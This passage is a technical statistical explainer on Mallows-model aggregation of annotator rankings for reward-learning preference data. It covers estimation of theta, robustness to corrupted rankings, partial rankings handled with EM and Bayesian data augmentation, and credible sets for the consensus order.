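If all annotators give the same ranking, the Borda order is that ranking and d̄ is zero. No finite θ gives an expected distance of zero, because every ranking still has positive probability. The likelihood therefore keeps increasing with θ, and the estimate is infinite. An infinite θ assigns zero probability to every ranking except the consensus, which amounts to assuming that annotators cannot make errors.

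When a prompt has only one annotator, the maximum likelihood estimate of θ is always infinite. The estimated consensus is that annotator's own ranking, so agreement is perfect, even though a single ranking contains no information about noise. InstructGPT usually had one labeller per comparison, so this method would have given infinite θ for most of its prompts.

Small panels often have the same problem. At θ = 0.35, which roughly matches the agreement among InstructGPT's labellers, two annotators rank four responses identically about 15% of the time, and three do so about 3% of the time. Unanimity is much more common with only two responses, where three annotators who each pick the better response with probability 0.84 all agree on 60% of pairs.

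The estimate of θ can also be too low. If two annotators give opposite rankings, every response has the same average rank, all orders fit equally well and the estimate of θ is zero. With two annotators per prompt, estimates could therefore range from zero (random rankings) to infinity (annotators who never err), even if the true θ were the same for every prompt. An analyst can avoid this by estimating one θ across many prompts or by placing a prior on it. When the annotators are unanimous, the Borda order is still well defined, but the fitted model gives no usable measure of how far to trust it.

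### How often the estimate is right

Crispino and colleagues tested the method on simulated rankings. For each combination of list length and number of rankers, they generated 100 datasets, each with a random consensus and a random θ. The range for θ was lower for longer lists, at 0.15–0.30 for 5 items, 0.05–0.10 for 10 and 0.025–0.05 for 14. The table gives some of their results, with the relative distances converted back to Spearman distances.

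| Items | Rankers | True order recovered exactly | Average distance from true order | Average error in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 100% | 0 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 50 | 54% | 1.3 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 200 | 97% | 0.1 | 3.4% |
| 14 | 50 | 8% | 5.7 | 6.1% |
| 14 | 200 | 63% | 0.9 | 3.1% |
| 14 | 500 | 98% | 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 25 | 50 | 0% | 27 | 4.0% |

The errors are mostly small. Swapping two neighbouring items gives a distance of 2. With 14 items and 50 rankers, the estimate was typically off by a distance of about 6, equivalent to three such swaps, out of a maximum of 910. Exact recovery is a demanding criterion for a long list because one misplaced pair counts as a failure. The rankings were simulated from the MMS itself, so the simulations test the estimation method, not whether people rank this way.

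The main difficulty in applying these results to reward learning is the number of rankers. The smallest panel in the study had 50 rankers, whereas a prompt in a preference dataset seldom has more than five annotators. The perfect score for five items is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on such a dataset.

For four responses, we can calculate the chance of an error directly from the model. The table shows how often the average ranks put A and B, the two best responses, in the right order when the consensus is A, B, C, D and θ is 0.35.

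| Annotators | A ahead of B | Tied | B ahead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Using five annotators instead of one removes only some of the errors, because the expected average ranks of A and B differ by only 0.66 and a single annotator's ranks vary by much more than that. The whole order is correct only if B and C, and C and D, are also ordered correctly. Distant pairs are much easier to order, and even one annotator ranks A above D with probability 0.97. A trainer with three annotators per prompt can therefore rely on the Borda order to separate good responses from bad ones, but not to pick the better of two close ones.

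Tang proves for the Kendall model that the probability of a wrong consensus falls exponentially with the number of rankings. For four items and a Kendall concentration of 1, at which an annotator orders two neighbours correctly 73% of the time, Tang's bound guarantees an error rate below 5% with 57 or more rankings. Fewer are probably enough, since the bound adds up the risks from all the wrong orders as if they never overlapped.

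Near-ties can persist even with a large panel. The *MSmix* paper includes a survey in which 99 Italian startups ranked seven features that help a company benefit from shocks. The three lowest-placed features had average ranks of 5.01, 5.15 and 5.38, and only 52 of the 99 startups ranked the feature averaging 5.15 above the one averaging 5.38. The Borda order places these two features sixth and seventh, as it would if all 99 startups had agreed.

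### Corrupted rankings

Annotators may click at random, read the scale backwards, or deliberately give misleading rankings. The Borda order is based on average ranks, which are sensitive to extreme values, so a few such rankings can in principle change it.

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) shows that the consensus order stays the same as long as corruption moves the vector of average ranks by less than Δ/√2, where Δ is the smallest gap between two average ranks. In the example, Δ is 0.4, the gap between B and C. If annotator 1 alone had answered C, A, D, B instead of A, B, C, D, the averages of B and C would have been 2.6 and 2.2, and they would have changed places. In general, one corrupted ranking among N can shift the gap between two responses by up to 2(n − 1)/N, where n is the number of responses. With four responses, that is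 1.2 ranks for five annotators but only 0.06 for 100.

In one experiment, Le Caillec and colleagues drew 100 rankings of eight items from a Kendall model with φ = 0.5 and replaced 30 of them with random ones. Over 100 trials, the Borda order had an average of 0.25 of its 28 pairs reversed. The average was 0.06 for the Kemeny order, 0.07 for Copeland's method, which ranks items by their majority wins minus losses, and 1.04 for an order based on median ranks. The comparison favours the Kemeny order because it is the maximum-likelihood estimate for the Kendall model, but Borda still did well. Random rankings pull every item's average rank towards the middle, which shrinks the gaps between items without favouring any particular wrong order.

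Reversed rankings are more dangerous than random ones because their errors all favour the same wrong order. When the 30 corrupted rankings were exact reversals of the true order, the paper reports 0.91 wrong pairs for Borda and 0.58 for Kemeny. The Kemeny figure is hard to reconcile with the stated design. An uncorrupted ranking puts two neighbours in the right order with probability 2/3, so on average only 47 of the 100 rankings would do so. Majorities would therefore tend to favour the wrong order for neighbouring items. The expected average ranks would still be in the right order, although the smallest gap between them would fall from 0.64 to 0.15. The claim that Kemeny is more robust than Borda thus has better support for random corruption than for reversals.

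Panel size matters more than the choice between these methods. In another experiment with a Kendall model, Le Caillec and colleagues looked for the lowest share of reversed rankings at which at least one trial gave a wrong order. For Borda with five items, that share was 12% with 500 voters, 6.5% with 250 and 1% with 100. Because 1% was the lowest share they tested, sampling noise may have caused some of the failures with 100 voters. With three to five annotators per prompt, one careless ranking is 20% to 33% of the data, and no aggregation method can reliably identify it from that prompt alone.

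## How are rankings that leave out some responses used?

Most preference data are incomplete. Some annotators pick the best of four responses, some rank only the few on their screen, and many simply choose between two. The MMS gives probabilities to complete rankings only. To use a partial ranking s, an analyst adds up the probabilities of all the complete rankings that are compatible with it:

P(s | ρ, θ) = Σ exp(−θ d(r, ρ)) / Z(θ),

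where the sum runs over every r in C(s), the set of complete rankings compatible with s. The kind of data determines which rankings belong to C(s):

- In a top-k list, the annotator sees every response and reports the best k in order. The list fixes these k positions, and all other responses come somewhere below them. With four responses, "A is best" is compatible with six complete rankings.
- An annotator who sees only a subset of the responses reports their relative order, but not their positions in the full list. "B above A above D" is compatible with four rankings, because C could go in any of four places.
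- A pairwise choice gives the relative order of two responses. "A above B" is compatible with 12 of the 24 rankings. Several choices by the same annotator narrow the set further, and they can imply others: A over B and B over D together imply A over D.

*Conditional independence and graphical models for rankings* (Pérez, 2026) uses the same kind of sum to define the probability of a relative order under any ranking model.

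A dataset has to record which responses each annotator saw. Suppose the consensus is A, B, C, D, θ is 0.1, and an annotator gives the ranking A, B, C. If the annotator never saw D, this ranking has a probability of 0.257, which is the sum over the four complete rankings that keep A, B and C in that order. If the annotator saw all four responses and listed the best three, D must be last, and the probability is 0.096.

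### Choosing the best of four

With the same consensus and θ, the six rankings that put A first have distances of 0, 2, 2, 6, 6 and 8. Their weights sum to 4.184, and dividing by Z = 10.378 gives a probability of 0.403 that an annotator names the consensus best response as best, compared with 0.25 for a random choice. The probabilities for B, C and D are 0.285, 0.191 and 0.121. If every consensus order is equally likely beforehand, these four probabilities are also the posterior probabilities that the chosen response is first, second, third or last in the consensus. The choice gives no information about the order of the other three responses.

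Developers often convert a choice of the best of four responses into three pairs, the winner against each loser. Treating these pairs as independent overstates the evidence. The best response in the consensus is 3.3 times as likely as the worst to win the four-way choice, but multiplying the probabilities of the three separate comparisons gives a ratio of 7.2.

A single choice identifies the top response nearly as well as a full ranking does. At θ = 0.35, three annotators who each name a favourite give A more votes than B with probability 0.74, equally many with probability 0.08 and fewer with probability 0.18. The corresponding figures for complete rankings by three annotators were 0.77, 0.07 and 0.16. But the trainer loses the order at the bottom, because C and D get the same number of votes, usually none, about 80% of the time.

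With Kendall distance, the probability of a top-k list can be calculated without summing over complete rankings. *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings* (Collas and Irurozki, 2021) shows that this probability is exp(−θd) times the normalising constant for the n − k unlisted items, divided by the constant for all n items, where d is the number of reversed pairs that include at least one listed item. Spearman distance has no such shortcut, but the lists in reward learning are short enough for a computer to sum over the complete rankings directly.

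### The model changes form on a subset

The table gives the probability of each order of A, B and D for an annotator who sees only those three of the four responses, when the consensus is A, B, C, D and θ is 0.1. These probabilities do not follow an MMS for three items.

| Order of A, B and D | Distance from A B D as a three-item ranking | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A B D | 0 | 0.307 |
| B A D | 2 | 0.240 |
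| A D B | 2 | 0.185 |
| B D A | 6 | 0.112 |
| D A B | 6 | 0.088 |
| D B A | 8 | 0.069 |

If C is left out of the consensus ranking A B C D, a three-item MMS centred on A B D would give B A D and A D B the same probability, since each differs from A B D by one swap of neighbours. But annotators reverse B and D less often than A and B, because C lies between B and D in the full consensus, and no value of θ can make a three-item MMS fit this difference.

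As a result, estimates of θ may not be comparable when annotators see different subsets. Suppose one group ranks A, B and C and another ranks A, B and D, and both follow the same four-response model with θ = 0.1. With enough data, an analyst who fits a three-item MMS to each group will estimate θ as about 0.12 for the group that saw C and 0.19 for the group that saw D. The group that saw D would seem more careful, although the only difference is that its responses lie farther apart.

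Average ranks also become misleading. Suppose one annotator ranks A, B, C in that order, and two others see only C and D and prefer C. The average ranks are 1 for A, 2 for B, 1.67 for C and 2 for D. This puts C ahead of B, even though the only annotator who saw both preferred B. The likelihood based on complete rankings doesn't mix ranks from different lists, and at θ = 0.1 it is highest for the consensus A, B, C, D. But the likelihood of A, C, B, D is only 0.2% lower, because two votes for C over D are more probable if C is well above D in the consensus. A few overlapping subsets can therefore leave the order almost undecided even when no two annotators disagree.

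### The EM algorithm

If an analyst had the complete rankings, the Borda order would be the maximum-likelihood estimate. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between filling in the missing ranks and computing that estimate. For a single consensus, the version by Crispino and colleagues works as follows:

1. List the complete rankings compatible with each partial ranking, and choose starting values for ρ and θ.
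2. Give each compatible ranking a weight equal to its probability under the current ρ and θ, divided by the total for all rankings compatible with the same partial ranking.
3. Compute the weighted average rank of every response, and sort by these averages to get a new ρ.
4. Find the θ at which the model's expected distance equals the weighted average distance from the new ρ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates stop changing.

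Suppose the current ρ is A, B, C, D, θ is 0.1, and an annotator has said only that A is the best. The six rankings that put A first get weights between 0.24 (for A, B, C, D) and 0.11 (for A, D, C, B). The weighted average ranks are 1 for A, 2.80 for B, 3.00 for C and 3.20 for D. Step 3 includes these ranks in its averages as if the annotator had reported them.

The ranks filled in for B, C and D reflect only the current estimate. If every annotator names only A, the algorithm returns B, C and D in whatever order it started with, although all six orders fit equally well. EM never lowers the likelihood between rounds, but it can stop at an order that is only locally the best, so the *MSmix* package can run it from several starting points. If the runs end in different orders with the same likelihood, the data are not enough to choose between them.

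A partial ranking can be compatible with many full rankings. If only the favourite among nine responses is known, there are 40,320 compatible rankings, which is manageable. Crispino and colleagues warn in their *MSmix* paper that memory becomes a problem when more than about ten positions are missing and the sample is large.

A Monte Carlo version for those cases keeps only one completed ranking per annotator. It first fills in the missing positions at random and computes the Borda order and θ as for complete data. Then, for each annotator, it draws a complete ranking from the fitted model, keeps the positions that the annotator reported, and fills the free positions with the remaining responses in the same order as in the draw. If an annotator named A as the best and the draw is D, B, A, C, the completed ranking is A, D, B, C. The algorithm then re-estimates ρ and θ and draws again.

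This shortcut is slightly inexact for Spearman distance, because fixing some positions changes the probabilities for the order of the rest. If ρ is A, B, C, D, θ is 0.1 and an annotator names C as the best, the model puts the others in the order A, B, D with probability 0.28, but an unrestricted draw puts them in that order with probability 0.31. The completed rankings are therefore slightly too close to the consensus, which should push the estimate of θ up a little. *MSmix* has a tuning constant that multiplies θ in the draws, and a value below 1 would offset some of this bias.

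### Bayesian data augmentation

EM produces a single estimate. To get a posterior, Vitelli and colleagues treat each annotator's missing ranks as unknown quantities and sample them together with ρ and θ, a method called data augmentation. The algorithm starts with a random ρ and θ and a random compatible ranking for each annotator. It then repeats two steps:

1. Update ρ and θ as if the current completed rankings were the data, with the same sampler as for complete rankings.
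2. For each annotator, propose another compatible ranking. Accept it with probability min{1, exp(−θ [d(new, ρ) − d(old, ρ)])}, and otherwise keep the old one.

Suppose ρ is currently A, B, C, D and θ is 0.1. An annotator named A as the best response, and their completed ranking is currently A, B, D, C, at distance 2 from ρ. A proposal to change it to A, D, C, B, at distance 8, is accepted with probability exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. The reverse change is always accepted when proposed. Over many rounds, the completed rankings vary as much as the model and the data allow, and the sampled values of ρ reflect the extra uncertainty from the missing ranks.

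For top-k lists, the proposal can simply shuffle the unlisted responses. For pairwise choices, most random rankings would contradict the annotator's choices, so the algorithm picks one response and moves it to a random rank between the responses it must stay below and those it must stay above. If an annotator declares a tie, the algorithm picks a winner at random in every round. The *BayesMallows* package, described by Sørensen, Crispino and colleagues (2019), accepts top-k lists, ordered subsets and pairwise choices.

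The completed rankings can also be used to predict annotators' preferences between responses they did not compare. Vitelli and colleagues simulated 200 annotators who each compared about 20 of the 105 possible pairs of 15 items. The annotators came from three groups with different consensus orders. A model with a single consensus order predicted 75% of the missing preferences correctly, and one with three predicted 79%. Both models' probabilities were well calibrated. For example, when the single-consensus model assigned a probability of 0.70 to 0.75, its prediction was right 74% of the time. The test used the footrule distance (the sum of absolute differences in rank) and data simulated from the same family of models, so it is weak evidence about human annotators.

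### Responses that nobody ranked

When annotators give top-k lists, some responses may appear on none of them. Vitelli and colleagues prove that if all orders have equal prior probability, the most probable consensus places every listed response above every unlisted one. An annotator who lists a response ranks it above all those left off the list, and an annotator who lists neither of two responses gives no reason to prefer either.

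They also state that an analyst can drop the responses nobody listed at the start without changing the most probable order of the others, which is useful when there are thousands of items. But the proof treats the likelihood as the same with and without those responses, which is true only if all annotators listed the same items. Suppose two annotators name A as the best and three list B first and C second. With θ fixed at 0.1, the most probable consensus for A, B and C alone is B, A, C. Adding a response D that nobody listed changes it to B, C, A, D, because the three annotators who left A off their lists may now have ranked it fourth instead of third. The likelihoods of the two orders are within about 6% of each other in both cases, so the theorem fails here only on a near-tie.

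The theorem does not cover responses that nobody saw. If one annotator ranks A above B above C, the likelihood at θ = 0.1 is 0.257 when an unseen D is first or last in the consensus and 0.307 when it is in between. The most probable consensus would therefore put D in the middle, even though there is no evidence about its quality. It is better to leave such a response out of the analysis.

### Contradictory choices

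An annotator who compares pairs may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No complete ranking is compatible with all three answers, so C(s) is empty and the likelihood is zero. Such contradictions can be common. In *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (Crispino, Arjas and colleagues, 2017), 46 listeners each heard 30 pairs of synthetic sounds and chose the sound in each pair that better suggested human movement, and 37 of them contradicted themselves at least once.

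The paper assumes that each listener has a personal ranking, drawn from a Mallows model, and sometimes makes a mistake when reporting it. If ε is the chance of a mistake, a ranking that contradicts m of an annotator's M answers gets the weight

ε^m (1 − ε)^(M − m).

The likelihood is the sum of the Mallows probabilities of all n! rankings, each multiplied by this weight. The analysis estimates ε, which must be below 0.5, along with ρ and θ. A more complex version makes mistakes more likely when two items are close in the listener's ranking. It gave very similar results, and Sørensen and colleagues included only the constant-error version in their package.

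In the example with three responses, the rankings A B C, B C A and C A B each contradict one answer, and the other three rankings contradict two. With ε = 0.1, θ = 0.1 and a consensus of A B C, the annotator's own ranking is A B C with probability 0.43, and B C A or C A B with probability 0.24 each. The other annotators' judgements, which shape the consensus, therefore help identify which answer was probably the mistake. The cycle itself gives almost no information about the consensus, because the likelihood of the cycle varies by less than 0.5% across the six possible consensus orders.

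The method can separate carelessness from differences in taste only if annotators can contradict themselves. Someone who compares only one pair per prompt cannot, so a wrong answer could equally come from a high ε or a low θ. OpenAssistant's drag-and-drop rankings prevent cycles, which makes the data more consistent but removes this evidence of mistakes.

### Accuracy with missing ranks

Crispino and colleagues tested EM on simulated top-k lists. They generated 100 datasets of 500 complete rankings for 10 items and another 100 for 15 items, then removed between two and six of the lowest positions from each ranking. They used two patterns, A and B, which differed in how often they removed each number of positions.

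| Data | True order recovered, 10 items | Average error in θ, 10 items | True order recovered, 15 items | Average error in θ, 15 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 1.75% | 100% | 1.75% |
| Pattern A | 100% | 1.92% | 100% | 1.76% |
| Pattern B | 96% | 1.99% | 90% | 1.82% |

The paper describes B as the heavier pattern, meaning it removes more positions, but the printed probabilities give an average of 5.0 positions removed under A and 4.0 under B, so the labels were probably switched. Whichever pattern is heavier, EM lost little accuracy. Missing ranks did more harm when the method also had to choose the number of groups. With complete data, it correctly found a single group in at least 99% of datasets, but under pattern B it did so in only 83% for 10 items and 82% for 15.

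These were favourable conditions. For 15 items, θ was between 0.5 and 0.6, more than ten times the values in the same paper's main simulations, so the rankings were very close to the consensus. There were also 500 rankers, and the number of missing positions was unrelated to their preferences.

Results with only a few partial rankings are much less encouraging. Hao and Austerweil (2025), in *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)*, combined two to four partial rankings, each giving the typical order in which one disease affects biological markers, into one order for patients with several diseases. In preliminary experiments, *BayesMallows* gave very different consensus orders each time it ran on the same data. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical, was about 0.1 across runs, compared with above 0.9 for a Bradley–Terry model.

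The paper does not establish the cause. The sampler may have needed more iterations, or many orders may have been almost equally probable, so that each run reported a different one. Bradley–Terry's stability doesn't show that its order was right, since a method can return the same answer every time from data that barely support it. The experiments used Kendall distance and longer lists than are usual in reward learning (the simulated diseases drew on 18 markers). For four responses, a program can compute the probability of all 24 orders, which removes the sampling problem. Data would still be scarce, because a prompt in a preference dataset receives only about two to four rankings.

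### When missing ranks are not random

Summing over C(s) assumes that an annotator holding any of the complete rankings compatible with a report would have been equally likely to give that incomplete report. This holds if a developer picks the subset of responses at random or asks everyone for exactly the best two. Crispino, Arjas and colleagues met this condition by assigning pairs at random and requiring an answer to each.

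Treating omitted responses as unseen fails if annotators choose what to leave out. Suppose each annotator omits the response they like least, and the analyst assumes they never saw it. With the consensus A, B, C, D and θ = 0.1, annotators rank A above D 73% of the time, but A is above D in only 69% of the reports that include both. D appears only when the annotator disliked another response more, so it looks better than it is. The analyst can correct this by recording the omitted response as last, which completes the ranking. This doesn't work if annotators skip a response because it is long or technical, since the omission then doesn't show where they would have ranked it.

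Letting annotators stop ranking at any point causes a similar problem. Someone who ranks two responses and stops may consider the rest equally bad, but the model assumes a definite order among them, without ties.

A developer's choice of which responses to show annotators is usually less harmful. If an older reward model selects the four most promising of 20 responses, the annotators' ranking is still valid evidence about those four. The analysis leaves out only whatever the selection implies about the other 16.

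Removing judgements after collection is more serious. The HelpSteer3 procedure keeps the three most similar judgements of each pair, so it discards those farthest from the majority. If five annotators each simply chose one of the two responses, at least three would always agree. Every pair would then appear unanimous after filtering, even if all five had guessed, and the estimate of θ would be infinite. To measure how much annotators disagree, an analyst needs the judgements from before any such filter.

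## How certain is the consensus order?

The Borda order is the best single estimate of the consensus, but it can be the same whether annotators almost all agree or barely agree. The posterior distinguishes these cases by showing whether the Borda order has nearly all of the probability or only slightly more than any other order.

### The posterior for a known concentration

Suppose that θ is known and that every order is equally likely to be the consensus before the rankings arrive. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of an order is then proportional to its likelihood. If T(ρ) is the total Spearman distance between ρ and the N rankings,

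P(ρ | rankings) = exp(−θ T(ρ)) / Σ exp(−θ T(ρ′)),

where the sum runs over all n! orders ρ′. Z(θ) drops out because it is the same for every order. Since T(ρ) = 2N(c_n − ρ·r̄), the numerator is proportional to exp(2θN ρ·r̄). The posterior therefore depends only on the average ranks and on the product θN. For the same averages, ten annotators at θ = 0.03 provide as much evidence as three at θ = 0.1.

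If three annotators all rank four responses in the order A, B, C, D, then T(ρ) is three times the distance between ρ and that ranking. The posterior is therefore an MMS with concentration 3θ, and the shared order has probability 1/Z(3θ). The last column of the table gives the size of the smallest 90% credible set, which is the number of orders needed to reach a total probability of 0.90, starting with the most probable.

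| θ | Shared order is the consensus | A is the best response | A is better than B | Orders in the 90% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4 |

At θ = 0.1, even when three annotators give the same ranking, the consensus has a 0.75 probability of differing from it somewhere. But three annotators this noisy would all agree on only 0.4% of prompts. If unanimous panels are much more common than that in a dataset, θ is probably higher and the shared rankings are more likely to match the consensus.

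### A prior centred on an average ranking

An analyst may know something about the order before collecting any rankings. Crispino and Antoniano-Villalobos express this knowledge with the prior

π(ρ) ∝ exp(−η₀ ‖ρ₀ − ρ‖²) ∝ exp(2η₀ ρ·ρ₀).

Here ρ₀ is the centre of the prior and η₀ is its strength. The centre can be any weighted average of rankings, which means any point in or on the solid whose corners are the n! rankings. For example, an analyst who knows only that A is the best of four responses can set ρ₀ = (1, 3, 3, 3), where 3 is the average of the remaining ranks. A centre of (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) gives the uniform prior for any η₀.

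This prior is conjugate, meaning that the posterior has the same form. For a known θ, the updated centre and strength are

ρ_N = (θN r̄ + η₀ρ₀) / (θN + η₀) and η_N = η₀ + θN.

If η₀ = θN₀, the centre becomes ρ_N = (N r̄ + N₀ρ₀)/(N + N₀). The prior then has the same effect as N₀ extra rankings with average ρ₀, and sorting the items by ρ_N instead of r̄ gives the most probable order.

The paper suggests averaging the rankings of two experts who disagree, so that the prior supports both equally. This prior does support both equally, but it may give a third order a higher probability. If one expert ranks three responses A, B, C and the other ranks them B, C, A, the average ranks are 2, 1.5 and 2.5. The most probable order under the prior is then B, A, C, which neither expert proposed. If the two rankings are opposite, the prior is uniform, as it would be with no experts.

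### When the concentration is unknown

In practice θ needs a prior too. With a uniform prior on the orders, the joint posterior is

P(ρ, θ | rankings) ∝ π(θ) exp(−θ T(ρ)) / Z(θ)^N,

and integrating over θ gives the probability of each order. For every positive θ, an order with a smaller total distance is more probable. Uncertainty about θ therefore never changes which of two orders is more probable, only by how much.

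Vitelli and colleagues use an exponential prior for α, their name for nθ, with a rate of 0.1 or 0.05. Crispino and Antoniano-Villalobos suggest the Jeffreys prior, which for this model is proportional to the standard deviation of the distance at each θ. In simulations with 20 items and at least 20 annotators, Vitelli and colleagues found that the prior made almost no difference, except when a strong prior was combined with very noisy data from the smallest panel.

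The prior on θ can make a large difference for the panels in reward learning. When three annotators rank four responses identically, the probability that their shared order is the consensus is above 0.99 under the exponential prior with rate 0.1 and about 0.98 under the Jeffreys prior. In the table above, it was 0.25 with θ fixed at 0.1 and 0.72 with θ fixed at 0.35. Although the exponential prior looks vague, its mean for four responses is θ = 2.5, at which an annotator reproduces the consensus exactly 98% of the time. Three identical rankings are consistent with that level of agreement.

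With one annotator, the posterior for θ is the same as its prior. Under the exponential prior, the annotator's own order then has a probability of 0.75, which comes entirely from the analyst's assumption about how careful annotators are. Hao and Austerweil gave up estimating θ from their few partial rankings and set it by hand. For a preference dataset, estimating a single θ across many prompts is a better option.

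### The sampler

For short lists, a program can calculate the posterior exactly. Nine responses have 362,880 orders, and each order's total distance needs computing only once because it doesn't depend on θ. For longer lists, Vitelli and colleagues use a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm that alternates between updating the consensus and updating θ:

1. Propose a new order ρ′ with a "leap-and-shift" move. Pick a response at random, move it to a random new rank at most L places away, and shift the responses in between by one place to close the gap.
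2. Accept ρ′ with probability min{1, R exp(−θ[T(ρ′) − T(ρ)])}, where R is the probability of proposing the reverse move divided by that of proposing this one.
3. Propose a new value θ′ from a log-normal distribution around θ. Accept it with probability min{1, [θ′π(θ′)/(θπ(θ))] [Z(θ)/Z(θ′)]^N exp(−(θ′ − θ)T(ρ))}.

Suppose the current order of six responses is A, B, C, D, E, F and L is 2. If the algorithm picks E, it can move E to rank 3, 4 or 6. A leap to rank 3 pushes C and D down one place, giving A, B, E, C, D, F. From rank 3, E could move to any of four ranks, so the return move has a probability of 1/24, compared with 1/18 for the original move. R is therefore 3/4. Without this correction, the algorithm would visit some orders too often because more moves lead to them.

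Z cancels in step 2 but not in step 3, so an unknown θ requires a value for Z. An approximation is usually good enough. In a test with 20 items and the footrule distance, Vitelli and colleagues found no visible change in the posterior when they estimated Z from 10,000 random rankings. Sørensen and colleagues describe the *BayesMallows* package, which uses this sampler with L = n/5 by default. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) builds on the same Bayesian model.

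### Thirty rankings of four responses

Crispino and Antoniano-Villalobos simulated 30 rankings of four items, here labelled A to D, from an MMS with θ = 0.06 and true consensus B, A, D, C. The simulated annotators are very noisy, each with only a 7% chance of reproducing the consensus, compared with 4% for a random ranking. The average ranks were 2.17 for B, 2.33 for A, 2.50 for D and 3.00 for C, so the Borda order matched the true consensus.

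The analysis treated θ as unknown, with the Jeffreys prior, and its posterior mean was 0.068. With a uniform prior on the orders, the eight most probable orders were:

| Order, best first | Total distance from the 30 rankings | Posterior probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B A D C | 220 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| A B D C | 230 | 0.172 | 0.539 |
| B D A C | 230 | 0.169 | 0.708 |
| A D B C | 250 | 0.049 | 0.757 |
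| D B A C | 250 | 0.049 | 0.806 |
| B A C D | 250 | 0.048 | 0.854 |
| A B C D | 260 | 0.029 | 0.883 |
| D A B C | 260 | 0.029 | 0.912 |

The Borda order is more than twice as probable as any other, but it is still probably wrong. More rankings would raise its probability slowly. If the averages stayed the same and θ were known to be 0.06, the probability would be 0.35 with 30 rankings and 0.91 with 150.

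The 90% credible set contains all eight of these orders, a third of the 24 possible ones. Six of them put C last, with A, B and D in every possible order above it. The other two put C third and D last. The set therefore supports ranking C as one of the two worst responses, but it barely constrains the order of the other three.

Adding up the probabilities of the orders that give a response a particular rank shows where the uncertainty lies:

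| Response | First | Second | Third | Last | Smallest 90% set of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.619 | 0.265 | 0.093 | 0.024 | 1 to 3 |
| A | 0.268 | 0.455 | 0.235 | 0.043 | 1 to 3 |
| D | 0.099 | 0.248 | 0.555 | 0.099 | 1 to 3, or 2 to 4 |
| C | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.118 | 0.835 | 3 to 4 |

These intervals are easy to read, but each one applies to a single response. The probability that all four hold at once is about 0.83. The intervals also don't show how the responses' ranks depend on each other. For example, the probability that D is last is 0.10, but it rises to 0.60 if C is not last.

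For training on pairs, the most useful summary is the probability that one response is better than another. The probability is 0.69 that B is better than A, 0.70 that A is better than D, 0.88 that D is better than C, and 0.96 that B is better than C. A trainer could rely on the last comparison and treat the first as highly uncertain, a distinction that the Borda order doesn't show.

The cumulative-probability consensus builds an order from the top. It takes the response most likely to be the best, then the remaining response most likely to be in the top two, then the one most likely to be in the top three, and so on. Here the order, with these probabilities, is B (0.62), A (0.72), D (0.90) and C (1.00). The last figure is always 1 because all four responses are in the top four, so it does not show how likely C is to be the worst. That probability is 0.84. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning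 with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) points out that the last figure is also always 1 in its ranking of 16 Formula 1 drivers.

With complete rankings and a uniform prior, the cumulative-probability consensus is always the Borda order. If A has a better average rank than B, any order that puts A above B is closer to the data, and so more probable, than the same order with the two swapped. Summing over these pairs of orders shows that A is more likely than B to be in the top one, the top two and so on, and that A is more likely than not to rank above B. The most probable order, the cumulative-probability consensus and the order of the posterior mean ranks therefore agree, although they may differ when the data include partial rankings.

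Gaffi, Josephs and Lin (2026), in *Exchangeable random permutations with an application to Bayesian graph matching*, warn that choosing the most probable rank for each response separately may not produce a permutation. For example, suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, A, C, and θ is 0.1. A and B each come first with probability 0.42 and second with probability 0.35. The most probable rank is 1 for both of them and 3 for C, so no response is ranked second. Gaffi and colleagues instead search for a single permutation that represents the whole posterior.

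In the same example, Crispino and Antoniano-Villalobos also tested the effect of a partly wrong prior. They centred it on B, A, C, D, which has the right top two but the wrong bottom two, and varied its sample size N₀.

| N₀ | True order, B A D C | Centre of the prior, B A C D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.367 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.579 | 0.129 |
| 10 | 0.527 | 0.257 |
| 15 | 0.410 | 0.417 |
| 20 | 0.303 | 0.546 |

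A weak version of this prior helps because its correct information about A and B outweighs its mistake about C and D. The true order fits the data better than the prior's centre does, by a total distance of 30, but it lies at a distance of 2 from that centre, so each prior ranking reduces its advantage by 2. The two orders therefore tie at N₀ = 15, and the small difference in the table is sampling error. A prior worth more than half as many rankings as the data can overturn a correct Borda order here.

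### What the 90% refers to

A 90% credible set holds at least 90% of the posterior probability, given the model, the prior and the rankings collected. For a confidence set, the 90% instead describes repeated use of the method. If many panels ranked the same responses and an analyst computed a set from each panel's rankings, at least 90% of those sets would contain the true order, whatever it was.

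For the Mallows model with Spearman distance, with a known θ and a uniform prior, a 90% credible set is also a 90% confidence set, provided that it includes all orders tied at its boundary. If the model is right, the set contains the true order at least 90% of the time, averaged over all possible true orders. Renaming the responses changes neither the model nor the prior, so the coverage is the same for every true order and is therefore at least 90% for each.

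This is an exception to the warning by Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, that credible sets for ranks cover the true ranks poorly in repeated use. Part of the reason they give is that the theorem that makes Bayesian and frequentist intervals agree in large samples doesn't extend to discrete quantities. The symmetry of the MMS makes that theorem unnecessary when θ is known, but their other objection, that coverage depends on the prior, applies when θ is unknown.

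With a single annotator, four responses and the exponential prior above, the 90% credible set consists of the annotator's own order and the three orders that differ from it by one swap of neighbours. This set contains the true consensus only 72% of the time if θ is 0.35, and only 33% of the time if θ is 0.1. The 90% is correct as an average over the prior, but the prior gives most of its weight to values of θ for which annotators hardly ever make mistakes.

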